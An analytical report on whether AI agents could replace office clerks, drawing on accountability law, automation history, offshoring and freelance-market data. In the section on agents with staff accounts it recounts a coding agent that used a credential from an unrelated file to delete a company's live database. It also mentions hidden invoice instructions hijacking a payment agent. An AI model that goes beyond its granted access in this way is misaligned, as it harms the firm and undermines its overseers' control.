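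### Signatures in law, audit and medicine

The law requires a named professional to sign some kinds of work. In US federal courts, a lawyer must sign each of a client's filings, which certifies that the lawyer made a reasonable inquiry first. In *Mata v. Avianca* (2023), a New York judge fined two lawyers and their firm $5,000 over a filing that cited cases ChatGPT had invented. When a firm audits a British company, the senior auditor must sign the report in his or her own name. An agent could do most of the research for a court filing or an audit, but a person would still have to sign it.

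Slaughter and May reports the UK Jurisdiction Taskforce's view that professionals could be negligent if they fail to check an AI's output, but also if they fail to use AI where a competent colleague would have.

Utah is testing whether AI can renew some prescriptions without a doctor's signature. Its pilot with the company Doctronic covers 190 common medications, excluding drugs for pain and ADHD. Under the plan Fortune (2026) describes, doctors review the first 250 renewals in each category of medication. The AI then handles renewals independently, and the company checks a 10% sample for safety. The Utah Department of Commerce's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement* reports no serious safety incidents, but describes the pilot as still in its first phase, in which someone with a license must authorize every request.

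Doctronic has malpractice insurance that covers the AI. The insurance provides some compensation, but it doesn't settle who is responsible. Normally, the doctor who signs a prescription is responsible for it. In *Utah is experimenting with a new role for AI* (2026), Michelle Mello, a health law professor at Stanford, told Marketplace that it is unclear whether the company will have the same responsibility, mostly because nobody has yet asked the courts to decide.

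### How many agents can one person supervise?

A signature means little if the person signing hasn't understood the work. Suppose an agent processes 100 invoices a day, about as many as a clerk who spends five minutes on each. If checking an invoice takes one minute, a person who spends all eight hours of her day checking can cover almost five agents. If she checks only a random tenth of the invoices, she can cover 48 agents.

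These ratios are optimistic because attention fades. In a 1940s experiment, the psychologist Norman Mackworth asked people to watch a pointer for occasional double jumps, and they missed noticeably more of them after the first half hour. Someone who checks 480 invoices a day and finds almost nothing wrong has a similar job. The job may get harder as agents improve, because a reviewer who hasn't seen an error for weeks stops expecting one. The CMA wants a person "actively checking" that an agent's decisions are correct, but a firm can appear to comply by having someone click "approve" all day.

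Managers already take responsibility for work they haven't checked line by line. An audit partner, for example, relies on junior auditors, but they have careers to protect and tend to make different mistakes. Twenty copies of one agent have no careers to protect and may all make the same mistake.

Sampling catches repeated mistakes more easily than single ones. If Doctronic's AI made the same error in 20 renewals, a 10% sample would have an 88% chance of including at least one of them, but it would miss a single error nine times out of ten. The initial review of 250 renewals is a fairly weak test, since an AI with a 1.2% error rate would have about a one in 20 chance of making no errors in it. Because sampling usually misses single errors, it suits most invoices but not changes to bank details.

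### Agents with staff accounts

When an agent uses an employee's accounts, as a drop-in worker would, its mistakes are harder to explain afterward. Lorica (2026) points out in *The AI Agents People Use at Home Are Showing Up at Work* that when employees connect personal agents to their work accounts, the company's audit logs record the agent's work as the employee's. The agent runs on the vendor's computers, where the company's security software can't monitor it. Lorica cites monitoring data in which Meta's personal agent, Muse, had touched corporate data at 39% of companies within six weeks of its launch.

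Companies can fix part of this by giving each agent its own account, limited permissions and a named person responsible for it. Zweifel-Keegan expects US firms to need detailed logs of who authorized a task, what the agent was allowed to do and which limits the firm enforced. Such a log could be more complete than an employee's memory, but it would be less useful for finding out why the agent acted, because the agent's explanation may be wrong.

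Giving an agent staff access is also a security risk. An agent with the accounts-payable clerk's login can pay suppliers, so instructions hidden in an invoice could cost the firm money. Hackers hijacked an AI tool when they robbed the cryptocurrency exchange Binance in October 2026.

An agent can cause similar damage without an attacker. In April 2026 a coding agent at PocketOS, a small company that makes software for car rental businesses, ran into a problem with a login credential. *Rogue AI Is Becoming a Corporate Alibi* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the agent found another credential in an unrelated file and used it to delete the storage volume that held the company's live database. A human programmer who found the same credential would probably have asked before using it.

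Tighter permissions would have prevented this. But an agent that needs its own account, a list of permitted actions and approval for large payments is not quite "drop-in".

### Does accountability block automation?

Firms are already accountable for work they can't fully inspect. The wholesaler can't read its payroll software's code or observe how its outside lawyers reach their advice. It relies on contracts, insurance and the results it can see, and it could do the same with an agent.

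This reply is good on compensation, and *Moffatt* supports it, but it is weaker on deterrence and explanation. A law firm can be sued and has a reputation to protect, while payroll software normally gives the same output for the same input, so last month's tests are a good guide to this month's behavior. An agent has neither advantage. Suppliers could make up much of the difference by accepting liability for their agents' errors, which would also be a strong selling point.

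Accountability therefore seems unlikely to block the automation of most office work. It is most likely to do so where the law requires a licensed signature, but even there an agent can do much of the work before the professional signs. Elsewhere, adoption will probably be slower while courts and insurers work out who pays for agents' mistakes, and a person will probably stay in charge of several agents. At one minute per invoice, two or three people could check all the work of agents that replaced ten accounts-payable clerks. At a firm with only one clerk, the checking would take less than two hours a day, and the clerk's manager could do it.

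## How did earlier predictions of office automation turn out?

When US companies started using computers for office data in the mid-1950s, some experts warned that the machines would displace large numbers of clerks. Mark (1987), in *Technological change and employment*, a review for the US Bureau of Labor Statistics, found that the number of clerical workers had instead kept rising for three decades. Between 1972 and 1986 it grew by 40%, faster than employment as a whole. Some clerical jobs did eventually disappear, but rarely when forecasters expected.

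### Any work a person can do, by 1985

Herbert Simon, an economist and computer scientist, helped write some of the first AI programs. In a 1957 lecture written with Allen Newell, he said there were already "machines that think, that learn, and that create". He expected them to handle the same range of problems as the human mind "in a visible future", which Conversable Economist (2020), an economics blog, takes to mean about ten years.

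Simon later predicted more definitely that within 20 years machines would be able to do "any work that a man can do". He published this prediction in *The New Science of Management Decision* (1960) and again in *The Shape of Automation for Men and Management* (1965), so the deadline was 1980 or 1985. According to Open Philanthropy (2016), such optimism may have arisen partly because some AI researchers thought it would be fairly easy to learn how the mind works. Simon still expected people to keep the jobs they did relatively best, including those that depend on dealing with others face to face.

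No machine could do all of a clerk's job in 1985, let alone any work a person can do. RealClearBooks' *Computers Don't Give a Damn* (2020) suggests that Simon may have been wrong only about the timing. But timing matters a lot to workers, because someone who started as a clerk in 1965 could have retired 40 years later without ever competing with a machine that could do the whole job. Sceptics made mistakes too. The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus wrote in 1965 that no chess program could play even amateur chess, which stopped being true within a few years.

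### The paperless office

In June 1975, Business Week asked technology executives about "The Office of the Future". George Pake, who ran Xerox's research center in Palo Alto, expected a revolution within 20 years. He was almost exactly right in predicting that by 1995 he would have a screen and keyboard on his desk and would call up documents and mail by pressing a button.

Vincent Giuliano of the consulting firm Arthur D. Little predicted that businesses would use less paper for records and correspondence by 1980, and that most record-handling would be electronic by 1990. Memphis Communications Corp (2014), which reprints part of the article containing his prediction, shows that about as many experts doubted the change was so close as expected it. The doubters were right about paper, as office use kept rising into the 1990s, partly because computers and printers made it so easy to produce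 printed pages.

Paper was also more useful than it looked. American Heritage retells a story from Sellen and Harper's book *The Myth of the Paperless Office* about a manager at a research laboratory who kept stacks of paper on every surface and could find any document within seconds. The manager had to hide the stacks in a closet whenever the head of the company visited, and his work slowed down for a week or two afterward.

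Some forecasters also expected remote work. A 1978 article in The Economist, reprinted in Infostory's *The office of the future is coming in dribs and drabs* (2015), said that in theory the new equipment would let any "paper-shuffler" work from home. It predicted that this would happen slowly, partly because different machines couldn't exchange data. Engineers had solved most of that problem by the late 1990s, but working from home became common only in 2020, when the pandemic forced offices to close. Computer use removes a similar obstacle for AI agents, and employers may again be slow to respond.

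### Leontief and Duchin's forecast for clerks

The Nobel laureate economist Wassily Leontief and Faye Duchin made the most detailed forecast of the 1980s, released in 1984 and published as a book in 1986. Their model estimated how computers would change each US industry's labor needs up to 2000. According to Hunt and Hunt's *Clerical Employment and Technological Change* (1986), it projected that clerical jobs would fall slightly, from 18.0 million in 1982 to 17.8 million in 1995, while total employment grew by a third. The clerical share of jobs would drop from 16.8% to 12.4%.

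In their forecast for typists, Leontief and Duchin assumed that a word processor would save 80% of a typist's time and that 70% of typists would have one by 1990. Multiplying these figures gives a 56% cut in the labor needed for the same typing. They also assumed that word processors would create no lasting extra work. The case studies they cited ranged from a 20% saving in labor at one research organization to output gains of 500% or more.

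Hunt and Hunt thought this last assumption was wrong, because people who can revise a document easily will revise it more often. They also objected that the model held demand fixed. If automation made banking or insurance cheaper, customers would buy more, and those industries would need more clerks than the model predicted. The model also ignored every source of productivity growth except computers, so it predicted that the number of farmers would rise by 46%.

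The number of clerical workers rose from 18.8 million in 1980 to 22.6 million in 2000, according to census figures, which use a slightly different definition. Their share of employment fell from 19.3% to 17.4%. Leontief and Duchin had expected a much larger drop over a shorter period. Hunt and Hunt, who saw no persuasive evidence of a significant decline in clerical jobs, were closer. But they were a little too optimistic about growth, since clerical employment rose by only 20% over those 20 years, while total employment rose by about 33%.

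The larger decline came later. Nearly one in five American workers had an office support job in 2002, according to a chart of BLS data reposted by Awesome Capital (2025). By 2024 the share was roughly one in eight, about what Leontief and Duchin had forecast for 1995. The definitions differ, but on this rough comparison their forecast was right about the direction and almost 30 years early.

### The office jobs that did shrink

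Outcomes differed greatly between jobs, which the overall figures don't show. The table compares the number of people in four US occupations in 1982 with the official forecast for 1995, both from Hunt and Hunt, and with recent official estimates.

| Occupation | 1982 | Official forecast for 1995 | 2023 or 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Typists | 975,000 | 1,129,000 | Under 50,000 |
| File clerks | 293,000 | 320,000 | Under 100,000 |
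| Switchboard operators | 170,000 | 211,000 | Under 60,000 |
| Bookkeeping and accounting clerks | 1,613,500 | 1,892,600 | 1,613,400 |

The BLS made the opposite mistake from Leontief and Duchin. It expected all four occupations to grow, even though the number of typists had already fallen by 23% during the 1970s.

Typists were vulnerable because typing was nearly the whole job. Once managers could type and correct their own letters, typists had little left to do. Secretaries used the same word processors but also arranged meetings, answered questions and dealt with visitors. Leontief and Duchin assumed that only 24% of secretaries typed full time and that the rest spent a fifth of their time on it. On those figures, typing took about 39% of secretaries' time, so word processors would have saved about 22% of their labor by 1990, compared with 56% for typists.

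The number of US bookkeeping clerks, the group that includes our accounts-payable clerk, is almost exactly the same as in 1982, despite four decades of spreadsheets and accounting software. But total US employment grew by about 60% over that time, so the clerks' share of it fell by more than a third. Automation may well have stopped the occupation from growing without causing a wave of layoffs.

### Bank tellers and the cash machine

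Economists often cite bank tellers as evidence that automation doesn't destroy jobs. Banks installed automated teller machines (ATMs) in large numbers from the late 1970s. Oks (2026), in *Why ATMs didn’t kill bank teller jobs, but the iPhone did*, reports that an ATM transaction cost a bank 27 cents and a teller transaction cost $1.07. But the number of US tellers rose from just under 300,000 in 1970 to about 600,000 in 2010, according to the University of Michigan's Ford School.

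The average branch needed about 13 tellers, down from 21, but cheaper branches and looser banking rules encouraged banks to open more. Oks quotes Autor's finding that between 1988 and 2004 the number of tellers per branch fell by more than a third while the number of urban branches rose by more than 40%. A fall of one third and a rise of 40% nearly cancel out, since ⅔ × 1.4 is about 0.93. Tellers also spent less time counting cash and more time selling loans and credit cards.

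The number of full-time tellers then fell from 332,000 in 2010 to 235,000 in 2016 and 164,000 in 2022, according to Oks. He blames the smartphone, which let customers deposit checks and move money without visiting a branch. Mobile banking removed much of the reason to have branches, whereas the ATM had taken over part of the tellers' work inside them. Bank of America closed about 40% of its branches between 2008 and 2025.

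The timing supports this explanation. ATMs had stopped spreading long before teller numbers fell, and there were about as many tellers in 2010 as in 2007, so the financial crisis is probably not the main cause. Branches also closed most often in wealthier areas, where people took up digital banking first. But part of the fall came during the pandemic, when customers had another reason to stay away from branches, so smartphones may not explain all of it.

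### Frey and Osborne's 47%

*The Future of Employment* (Frey and Osborne, 2013) estimated that 47% of US jobs were at high risk of automation, perhaps within a decade or two. The two Oxford researchers first judged, with help from machine-learning experts, whether each of 70 occupations could be fully automated. They then fitted a statistical model relating those judgments to features of the jobs, such as the need for originality or persuasion. They used the model to give each of 702 occupations a probability of being automatable, and counted anything above 70% as high risk.

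*Oops* (2022), from the technology think tank ITIF, treats Frey and Osborne's figure as a forecast that 47% of jobs would be eliminated within 20 years, and points out that nothing like this had happened after nine years. But Frey and Osborne estimated how many jobs could be automated, not how many of them firms would automate. This defends them against ITIF's criticism, but it also means that no number of surviving jobs could prove their estimate wrong.

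A fairer test is whether the jobs they rated as risky did worse than others. *Behind the headline number* checked their predictions against changes in US employment by occupation from 2013 to 2018. The predictions added nothing to the older method of asking how routine each job was. The paper also criticizes the original judgments, on which all 702 probabilities depend, as subjective.

Arntz, Gregory and Zierahn responded to Frey and Osborne in a 2016 study for the OECD. They argued that people with the same job title do different things, so they used a survey of individual workers' tasks rather than assessing whole occupations. They estimated that 9% of US jobs were automatable. Frey and Osborne had given bookkeeping clerks a 98% probability of being automatable, for example, but Arntz and colleagues found that only 24% of these clerks could do their jobs without group work or face-to-face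 contact. The Obama White House cited both estimates in its report on AI and the economy, as emptywheel's *The Future of Work Part 4* (2017) notes.

The lower figure is more believable for the technology of the time, but it has weaknesses. Arntz and colleagues built on Frey and Osborne's probabilities, so their estimate depends on the same 70 judgments. They also counted only jobs above the 70% threshold, although a firm that automates half the work in every job may eventually employ fewer people. Contact with colleagues also protects a clerk less if the clerk works from home, since an agent can use the same chat and e-mail.

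Ten years later, Frey and Osborne reassessed their work in light of ChatGPT and concluded that generative AI was not yet an automation technology (Meyer, 2023).

### Software robots that clicked

During the 2010s, companies such as Blue Prism and UiPath sold software that operated other programs through the screen. They called it robotic process automation (RPA). A developer would record or write a script that opened an invoice, copied the amount, pasted it into the accounting system and clicked "save". Like today's computer-use agents, RPA worked with old software that had no API. Sellers promised quick savings without replacing a firm's existing systems, and some called their products a "digital workforce".

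Robotic process automation (RPA) worked well for large volumes of identical work, but the scripts broke easily. A script found a field by its position or its internal label, so it could fail when an update moved a button or a new message covered the window. If the script kept running after such a change, it could type an amount in the wrong place. A firm with 50 scripts, each of which broke twice a year, would need about two repairs a week.

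Exceptions also limited automation, because a script could handle only the cases its developers had anticipated and passed the rest to a person. Suppose the accounts-payable clerk handles 100 invoices a day, of which 80 are routine and take three minutes each, while the other 20 take 13 minutes each. A script that handled all the routine invoices would process 80% of the total but save only 240 of her 500 minutes. Much of the remaining work would require the kind of judgment that Autor thought people couldn't write down as rules.

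Robotic process automation (RPA) is probably the closest precedent for computer use, and it shows that access to the screen isn't enough to replace a clerk. An AI agent should have much less trouble than RPA with a button that has moved, because it looks at the screen again before each action. It can also attempt exceptions, although it may get them wrong.

### Why the forecasts failed

Forecasters often expected the technology to arrive sooner than it did. Simon is the clearest case, but Leontief and Duchin also expected firms to adopt word processors and reorganize around them much faster than they did. Respondents to the AI Digest survey, however, underestimated how fast OSWorld scores would rise in 2025. Forecasts have been too early more consistently for changes in employment than for what machines can do.

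Early forecasters also treated a task as if it were a whole job. This did little harm in forecasts about typists, but it misled them about bookkeepers, whose work includes finding out why two records disagree. To predict whether a job will disappear, a forecaster has to ask what the people who hold it would do with the time they saved.

The third error was to ignore growth in demand. If automation cuts the labor needed for each unit of output by a share s, output has to grow by s/(1 − s) to keep employment the same. When the number of tellers per branch fell by 38%, banks needed about 61% more branches to keep the same number of tellers. Hunt and Hunt calculate that between 1972 and 1982, US finance lost 138,000 clerical jobs because it relied less on clerks, but gained 881,000 because the industry grew.

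This protection is limited. By the same formula, if automation saved 90% of the labor, output would have to grow tenfold to keep employment the same, and few businesses would need ten times as many invoices.

### Why general agents could be different

Growing demand created jobs in the past because people still had to do part of the extra work. An ATM could dispense cash but couldn't sell a loan, so a bank that opened a new branch had to hire tellers. Word processors led to more drafts, which someone had to type. An agent that could do every task in a remote job could also do the extra work that lower prices created, including tasks nobody has thought of yet, so a firm with more customers would run more copies of the agent instead of hiring people.

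Even Oks, who doubts that AI will soon cause mass job losses, thinks it will change the economy faster than earlier technologies did, because it is "literally a machine that can think and do things itself". Frey told the Oxford Martin School (2019) that machine learning had extended automation beyond simple, rule-based work.

This argument applies only to agents that can do the whole job, and Claude Fable 5.2 still failed 17 of the 56 simulated workdays on ORGWorld. As long as people have to handle what agents can't, the history of tellers and bookkeepers remains a useful guide. Simon's expectation that machines would do any kind of work is a weaker objection to the argument, because in 1965 he was extrapolating from programs that solved puzzles and proved theorems in logic, while today's agents already complete 41% of the freelance projects on the Remote Labor Index.

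## What does offshoring show about handing over remote work?

For decades, firms have been able to hire cheaper remote workers in other countries. Suppose the wholesaler replaces its accounts-payable clerk with a contractor in Manila. She uses the same login, reads the same inbox and charges much less, but she has never met the warehouse manager. An AI agent would start the job in much the same position.

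Offshoring is a useful comparison because it largely sets aside the question of skill. A good offshore contractor already meets the conditions of the milestone argument: she can do the whole job through a computer, has the skill and costs less. If firms still kept most such jobs in their own country, something other than ability or cost must have stopped them, and it might also stop them from hiring AI agents.

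### A quarter of US jobs

In 2006 the economist Alan Blinder guessed that 42 to 56 million US jobs, or 30% to 40% of the total, might be offshorable, meaning that people abroad could do them. He had sorted the jobs only by industry. In *How Many US Jobs Might be Offshorable?* (2009), he instead examined 817 occupations, asking whether the worker had to be at a particular place in the US, whether she had to be near her colleagues, and whether that whole group had to be in the US.

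| Where the work has to happen | Blinder's category | Jobs in 2004 | Examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anywhere | Highly offshorable | 8.2 million | Programmers, data entry keyers |
| Near colleagues, who could all be abroad | Offshorable | 20.7 million | Factory workers, credit analysts |
| Near colleagues, who have to be in the US | Hard to offshore | 8.8 million | Shipping clerks, radio announcers |
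| At a particular place in the US | Non-offshorable | 92.6 million | Taxi drivers, nurses |

The top two rows contain 22% of the jobs, and the top three contain 29%. Blinder's middle estimate was 25.6%. He also read the O*NET job descriptions and used his own judgment to score occupations from 0 to 100, giving bookkeeping clerks 84 and bill collectors 65.

Blinder's index of how offshorable jobs are ignores how much skill they take, because people abroad can be just as skilled. A drug company scientist's job is offshorable even though nobody could reduce it to rules. The index therefore measures something close to whether a job can be done through a computer, which is what the first premise of the milestone argument is about.

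He expected only a fraction of offshorable jobs to move. "Offshorable" and "offshored" differ in the same way as "automatable" and "automated".

### What happened to those jobs

*Overboard on Offshore Fears* (Ozimek, 2019) compared Blinder's offshorability scores with a decade of job growth in 414 occupations and found no relationship. The most offshorable occupations grew about as fast as the least offshorable. Of 26 "highly offshorable" occupations with data, 15 gained jobs and 11 lost them, according to a New York Times report quoted in Marginal Revolution's *The white collar job apocalypse did not happen* (2019). Data entry shrank, for example, while the number of actuaries grew. Together, these occupations lost fewer than 200,000 jobs in ten years.

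More of the people in the offshorable jobs now worked from home, and Ozimek concluded that firms had used the new technology mainly to hire remote workers within the US. Even on Upwork, where clients can hire from almost anywhere, US clients hired more Americans than people of any other nationality. He thought a shared language and culture were part of the reason.

Ozimek worked for Upwork, which profits from remote work and had an interest in making it look harmless. His test also can't show how many more jobs these occupations would have added without offshoring, since an occupation can grow in the US while growing much faster in India. And offshoring can hold down pay for workers whose jobs never move, because an employer who could hire abroad has less reason to offer a raise, as the Economic Policy Institute argued. But a large wave of offshoring would probably have shown up in his data,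 and it didn't.

### Telemigrants and the pandemic

In *The Globotics Upheaval* (2019), the economist Richard Baldwin still argued that office workers would soon face new competition from both "telemigrants", who live in one country and work in another country's offices, and software that does office work, at the same time. He expected machine translation to let many more people abroad compete, and thought both changes would come faster than workers could adjust. He expected the remaining jobs to be those that require people to be together in person.

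A year later, the pandemic forced firms to try remote work on a large scale. The share of US workers who mainly worked from home had risen from 3.3% in 2000 to 5.2% in 2017. According to the Census Bureau, it reached about 18% in 2021 and was still about 14% in 2023. Some work also turned out to be easier to do remotely than Blinder had assumed. He had classed college teaching as non-offshorable, but in 2020 professors taught by video for months.

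During the pandemic, managers got used to supervising people they rarely saw, and firms moved more of their records online. But most employees who went home already knew their colleagues and stayed on the same payroll, under the same laws and in roughly the same time zone. The pandemic therefore removed only some of the obstacles to hiring abroad. It probably helped AI agents more, since they need records to be online but aren't hindered by time zones.

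### Which obstacles would an agent remove?

| Obstacle | With a contractor abroad | With an AI agent |
|---|---|---|
| Time zones and language | Questions wait overnight, and some meaning gets lost | Mostly removed |
| Choosing someone untested | Interviews, ratings and trial jobs for each person | Reduced, because copies of a model perform alike |
| Specifying the work | Someone has to write down what colleagues take for granted | Kept |
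| Checking quality | Someone has to inspect the work | Kept, and harder when the work looks finished |
| Local knowledge | Weak at first, but grows over the years | Kept, and worse if the agent doesn't learn |
| Law | Foreign contracts, taxes and data rules | No employment contract, but data rules still apply |
| Trust | The contractor has a reputation and future income to lose | Worse |
| Management time | Explaining, reviewing and chasing | Less waiting, but much of the explaining and reviewing remains |

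The best evidence on choosing someone untested comes from freelance websites. In a 2014 study, the economist Amanda Pallais hired 952 randomly chosen people to do data entry through oDesk, now part of Upwork. Other clients were then more likely to hire them than similar applicants she had turned away, and detailed public feedback also improved their chances. Many capable people had apparently lacked work only because nobody had tried them. Christopher Stanton and Catherine Thomas found in 2016 that newcomers who belonged to an agency got work more easily and at higher pay. This advantage faded once good independent workers had earned ratings.

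An agent needs far less of this. Thousands of firms can try a new model within weeks, and what they learn applies to every copy. Each firm still has to test whether the model can handle that firm's records and customs, and may have to test again when the developer releases a new version.

Specifying the work is as hard as ever. Makhana Mornings' *Bigger AI freelance budgets do not necessarily mean better hourly pay* (2026) gives the example of a software brief that could require a prototype, a connection to the client's existing system, testing and documentation. A freelancer who doesn't list these before quoting a price may end up doing some of them unpaid, which gives freelancers a strong reason to ask what the client means. Agents have no such reason, and in the SWE-CoWork test they often settled for incomplete requirements.

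Management time can cancel out a low wage. If a firm hires a contractor at $8 an hour instead of a clerk at the median wage of $24.36, it saves $654 over a 40-hour week. If a manager's time costs $60 an hour, that pays for about 11 hours of extra management. An agent that cost nothing would save $974, enough for about 16 hours. Replacing the contractor with the agent therefore pays for only about five more hours of explaining and checking. Firms that found offshoring too much trouble at $8 an hour are unlikely to change their minds unless the agent is also less trouble to manage.

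### Freelance work since ChatGPT

Freelance markets should show the effects of AI early. The economist Xiang Hui told WashU Olin's *Study* (2023) that there is "little friction in this marketplace". Ramp's *AI's first substitution* adds that a firm can stop hiring freelancers without paying severance, and that most of their assignments are well defined and require little knowledge of the firm.

The first studies found losses in work that ChatGPT could do. Brookings' *Is generative AI a job killer?* reports that Hui and colleagues estimated that freelancers in the more exposed occupations had 2% fewer contracts and earned 5% less. Another study, covered by The Decoder, found that postings for jobs such as writing and coding fell 21% relative to those for jobs that depend more on manual skills. Teutloff et al. (2025) found that demand fell 20% to 50% for writing, translation and other work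 that ChatGPT could replace, but nearly tripled for people who could build AI chatbots.

The decline has since spread. 虎嗅网's *扒了自由职业平台的数据，我发现普通人赚外快越来越难了* (2026) reports that Upwork's managers told investors in early 2026 that AI was hurting contracts worth $500 or less. An outside count of 2.2 million projects posted on Upwork in 2025 found fewer postings in 11 of 12 categories, with falls of 32% in writing and 20% in translation. In the first half of 2026, entry-level projects fell by 29.3%, compared with 19.1% for the whole market. AI may not explain all of this, since a weak economy or a rival website would also reduce postings. But simple, cheap projects fell more, as one would expect if clients were using AI instead. This larger fall also worsens the problem Pallais studied, because newcomers have fewer small jobs on which to prove themselves.

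Most of these clients probably used a chatbot themselves rather than hiring an AI agent to replace the freelancer. Someone who once paid $50 for a product description can now ask a chatbot for one and edit the result. She already knows what she wants and can judge the text in a minute, so she barely faces two of the main obstacles to handing over work. Such cases are weak evidence of how quickly a firm could hand over a whole job to a drop-in worker.

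OpenAI and Upwork gave a more optimistic account in November 2026. Their joint research, presented in OpenAI's *Work at the Frontier*, found that AI-related projects had larger budgets and involved new combinations of skills. Makhana Mornings reports that fixed-price budgets were about 52% higher than for other projects of the same type posted in the same month, and that hourly contracts involved about 41% more hours in the first 90 days. But the hourly rates clients offered were only 1.5% higher.

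These figures are associations, so they can't show that AI created the extra work. They also cover only posted projects, which leaves out work that clients did with a chatbot instead. Both companies have an interest in the result. OpenAI wants people to see its products as creating work, and Upwork needs freelancers and investors to believe that freelancing has a future. Upwork's *AI Trends on the World's Work Marketplace* calls substitution "real, but limited and transitional" and says that freelancers doing AI-related work earn over 40% more per hour than others. The joint study compared projects within the same field and found a premium of 1.5%, which suggests that most of the 40% comes from the fields these freelancers work in, although the study measured offered rates instead of earnings.

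### Price up, credentials down

In *Human Capital, AI, and Labor Commoditization*, Siddiq and Zhang (2026) studied which freelancers clients choose, using data on 49,610 people and 2.26 million contracts on Upwork between January 2021 and March 2026. Their model used each person's profile, education, experience, ratings and hourly rate to predict how much work they would get. Siddiq and Zhang measured how much each factor contributed to the prediction, and compared how these contributions changed after ChatGPT's release in fields with more and less exposure to AI.

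In the fields most exposed to AI, credentials, reputation and other profile details became about 7.8% less important than in a field with no exposure, and price became about 1.1% more important. Demand also moved toward cheaper freelancers. Siddiq and Zhang think clients may have concluded that AI makes freelancers' work more alike, so paying extra for an expert makes less sense. This fits the customer-support study, in which the AI assistant helped weak workers but not the best ones. It also fits the finding in INFORMS's *Generative AI Is Upending Freelance Work* that top freelancers lost the most.

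The changes are modest. The profiles and hourly rates come from a single day in March 2026 and leave out people who had closed their accounts. Clients may also change their minds. Earlier research cited by Siddiq and Zhang found that clients tend to try cheap freelancers with weak reputations first, then move to better-rated ones after a bad experience. Some may already be having bad experiences, as advertisements for people to clean up AI-generated work rose by 87%, according to a Guardian report cited in *AI Slop Cleanup Job Listings Up 87%, Report Says* (Southern, 2026).

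If the shift toward price lasts, it weakens one of Ozimek's explanations for why offshoring stayed small. He argued that manufacturing moved abroad quickly because firms cared mostly about cost. Quality matters more in office work, he said, because the product is "less of a commodity". AI may be making some of that work a commodity. In the short run this could increase offshoring, because a cheap freelancer abroad who uses AI can compete with an expensive one at home.

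### Outsourcing firms in India and the Philippines

Work that a company has already sent abroad is probably easier to give to an agent than work it has kept. To send it abroad, the company had to write down procedures, set up remote access and decide how to measure quality, and an agent needs all three. This puts call centers and back offices in India and the Philippines at particular risk.

There is less evidence about these firms than about freelancers. In July 2025 India's largest IT services company, Tata Consultancy Services, announced about 12,000 job cuts, roughly 2% of its workforce. Its chief executive blamed a mismatch of skills and denied that AI was the cause. The customer-support study gives a rough idea of how AI could affect offshore work, since most of the workers in it were in the Philippines. With a 15% gain in output per hour, serving the same number of customers would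 take about 13% fewer workers. An agent that handled chats on its own, instead of only suggesting replies, could reduce the number much further, unless lower prices led companies to offer a lot more support.

### Agents can be copied

Offshoring tends to slow its own growth, because each new contract makes the next worker more expensive. Blinder mentions reports from the 2000s that Indian firms such as Infosys and Wipro were running short of qualified workers, which pushed up wages. Adding agents takes more computing power, which can also run short, but it doesn't depend on educating more workers.

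Copying an agent also spreads the work of explaining a job across all the copies. Suppose a firm needs 400 hours to write down its payment rules and test an agent on them. For a company with 200 clerks, that is two hours per job, and the work would not be lost when someone resigned. If the company hired 200 contractors instead, it would have to train each one. But the wholesaler has only one clerk, and 400 hours is ten weeks of her time. It could buy an agent that already knew standard bookkeeping, but someone would still have to explain the wholesaler's customers and suppliers to it.

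Offshoring is therefore good evidence that low prices and remote access are not enough to make firms hand over a job. It is weaker evidence that firms will be slow to hand jobs to agents, because some of the obstacles that protected office workers from foreign competition don't apply to software, and a large company can spread the cost of overcoming the others across many copies of an agent. A bank that already has thousands of clerks in Manila could replace them with agents fairly quickly once the agents were reliable enough. The wholesaler, which never found it worth hiring even one contractor there, would probably take much longer.

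## Will agents fill existing jobs, or will firms reorganize around them?

The wholesaler could give an agent its accounts-payable clerk's login and change nothing else, or it could rebuild the way it pays suppliers so that the clerk's job no longer exists. Firms have usually been slow to reorganize, so automation can spread faster if agents fit into existing jobs.

### Why adoption could stay low and then jump

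Aschenbrenner expected weaker models to need "tons of schlep", meaning tedious work to change a firm's workflows and connect the model to its systems. A drop-in worker would avoid most of this work. He thought it plausible that the integration would take longer than the "unhobbling" that turns a chatbot into a colleague. In that case, drop-in workers would arrive before firms had finished integrating earlier models, and the economic value of AI would jump, which he compared to a sonic boom.

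Firms that expect agents to soon work without a custom connection to their software have a reason to wait. Suppose a wholesaler could pay $40,000 to connect today's model to its accounting system and save $20,000 a year. If an agent that needs no connection is 18 months away, the wholesaler would save only $30,000 before then and lose $10,000 overall. Aschenbrenner's argument therefore predicts low adoption today, but his critics predict it too.

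### What factories did with electric motors

The critics' favorite precedent is the electrification of factories, which the economist Paul David compared with computers in 1990. Pethokoukis (2023) recounts in *The dynamo, the computer, and ChatGPT* that electric motors drove less than 5% of factory machinery in 1900, about 20 years after the first practical light bulb. In a steam-powered factory, one large engine turned long overhead shafts, and belts carried the power down to the machines. At first, owners replaced the engine with an electric motor and kept the shafts.

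The larger gains came when each machine got its own motor. David and Wright explain in *General Purpose Technologies and Surges in Productivity* (1999) that factories no longer needed heavy shafts, so they could occupy lighter, single-story buildings. Owners could arrange machines in the order of the work and change one department without shutting down the whole plant. For about three decades, manufacturing output had grown less than 1% a year faster than inputs of labor and capital. Between 1919 and 1929, it grew more than 5% a year faster.

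Owners had waited partly because replacing plants that still worked didn't pay. Electricity also didn't become much cheaper until the 1910s. And electrification doesn't fully explain the gains of the 1920s, because the end of mass immigration had raised wages sharply, and employers responded by hiring more carefully and keeping workers longer.

By 1919 electricity supplied just over half of factory power, but most of the productivity gains were still to come. Many owners had used the motor as a drop-in replacement, which worked, but not very impressively. Agents could likewise fill many jobs before they make firms much more productive.

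Reorganizing can make a firm look less productive at first. Erik Brynjolfsson, Daniel Rock and Chad Syverson call this the "productivity J-curve". Suppose ten clerks process 1,000 invoices a day, and two of them spend a year redesigning the process and testing agents. The other eight process 800 invoices a day, so measured productivity falls by 20%. The new process is valuable, but the statistics mostly don't count it as output. Productivity rises later, when the firm starts using the new process.

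### Approvals and handovers designed for people

Office procedures resemble the old shafts in some ways. The wholesaler's manager approves payments on Thursdays because it suits her week. Invoices arrive as documents because people have to read them. An agent that replaced the clerk might process an invoice in one minute instead of five, but the payment would still wait until Thursday. Similarly, the scripted software robots of the 2010s sped up some steps without changing the procedure.

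*Chaining Tasks, Redefining Work* (Demirer, Horton and colleagues, 2026) shows why the order of the steps matters. In its model, a person has to check the AI's work only at the end of an unbroken run of AI steps. Suppose an invoice requires four steps that take the clerk two minutes each, or eight minutes in total. Checking takes her three minutes, whether the AI has done one step or all four. If the work fails the check, the AI repeats the whole run and she checks again.

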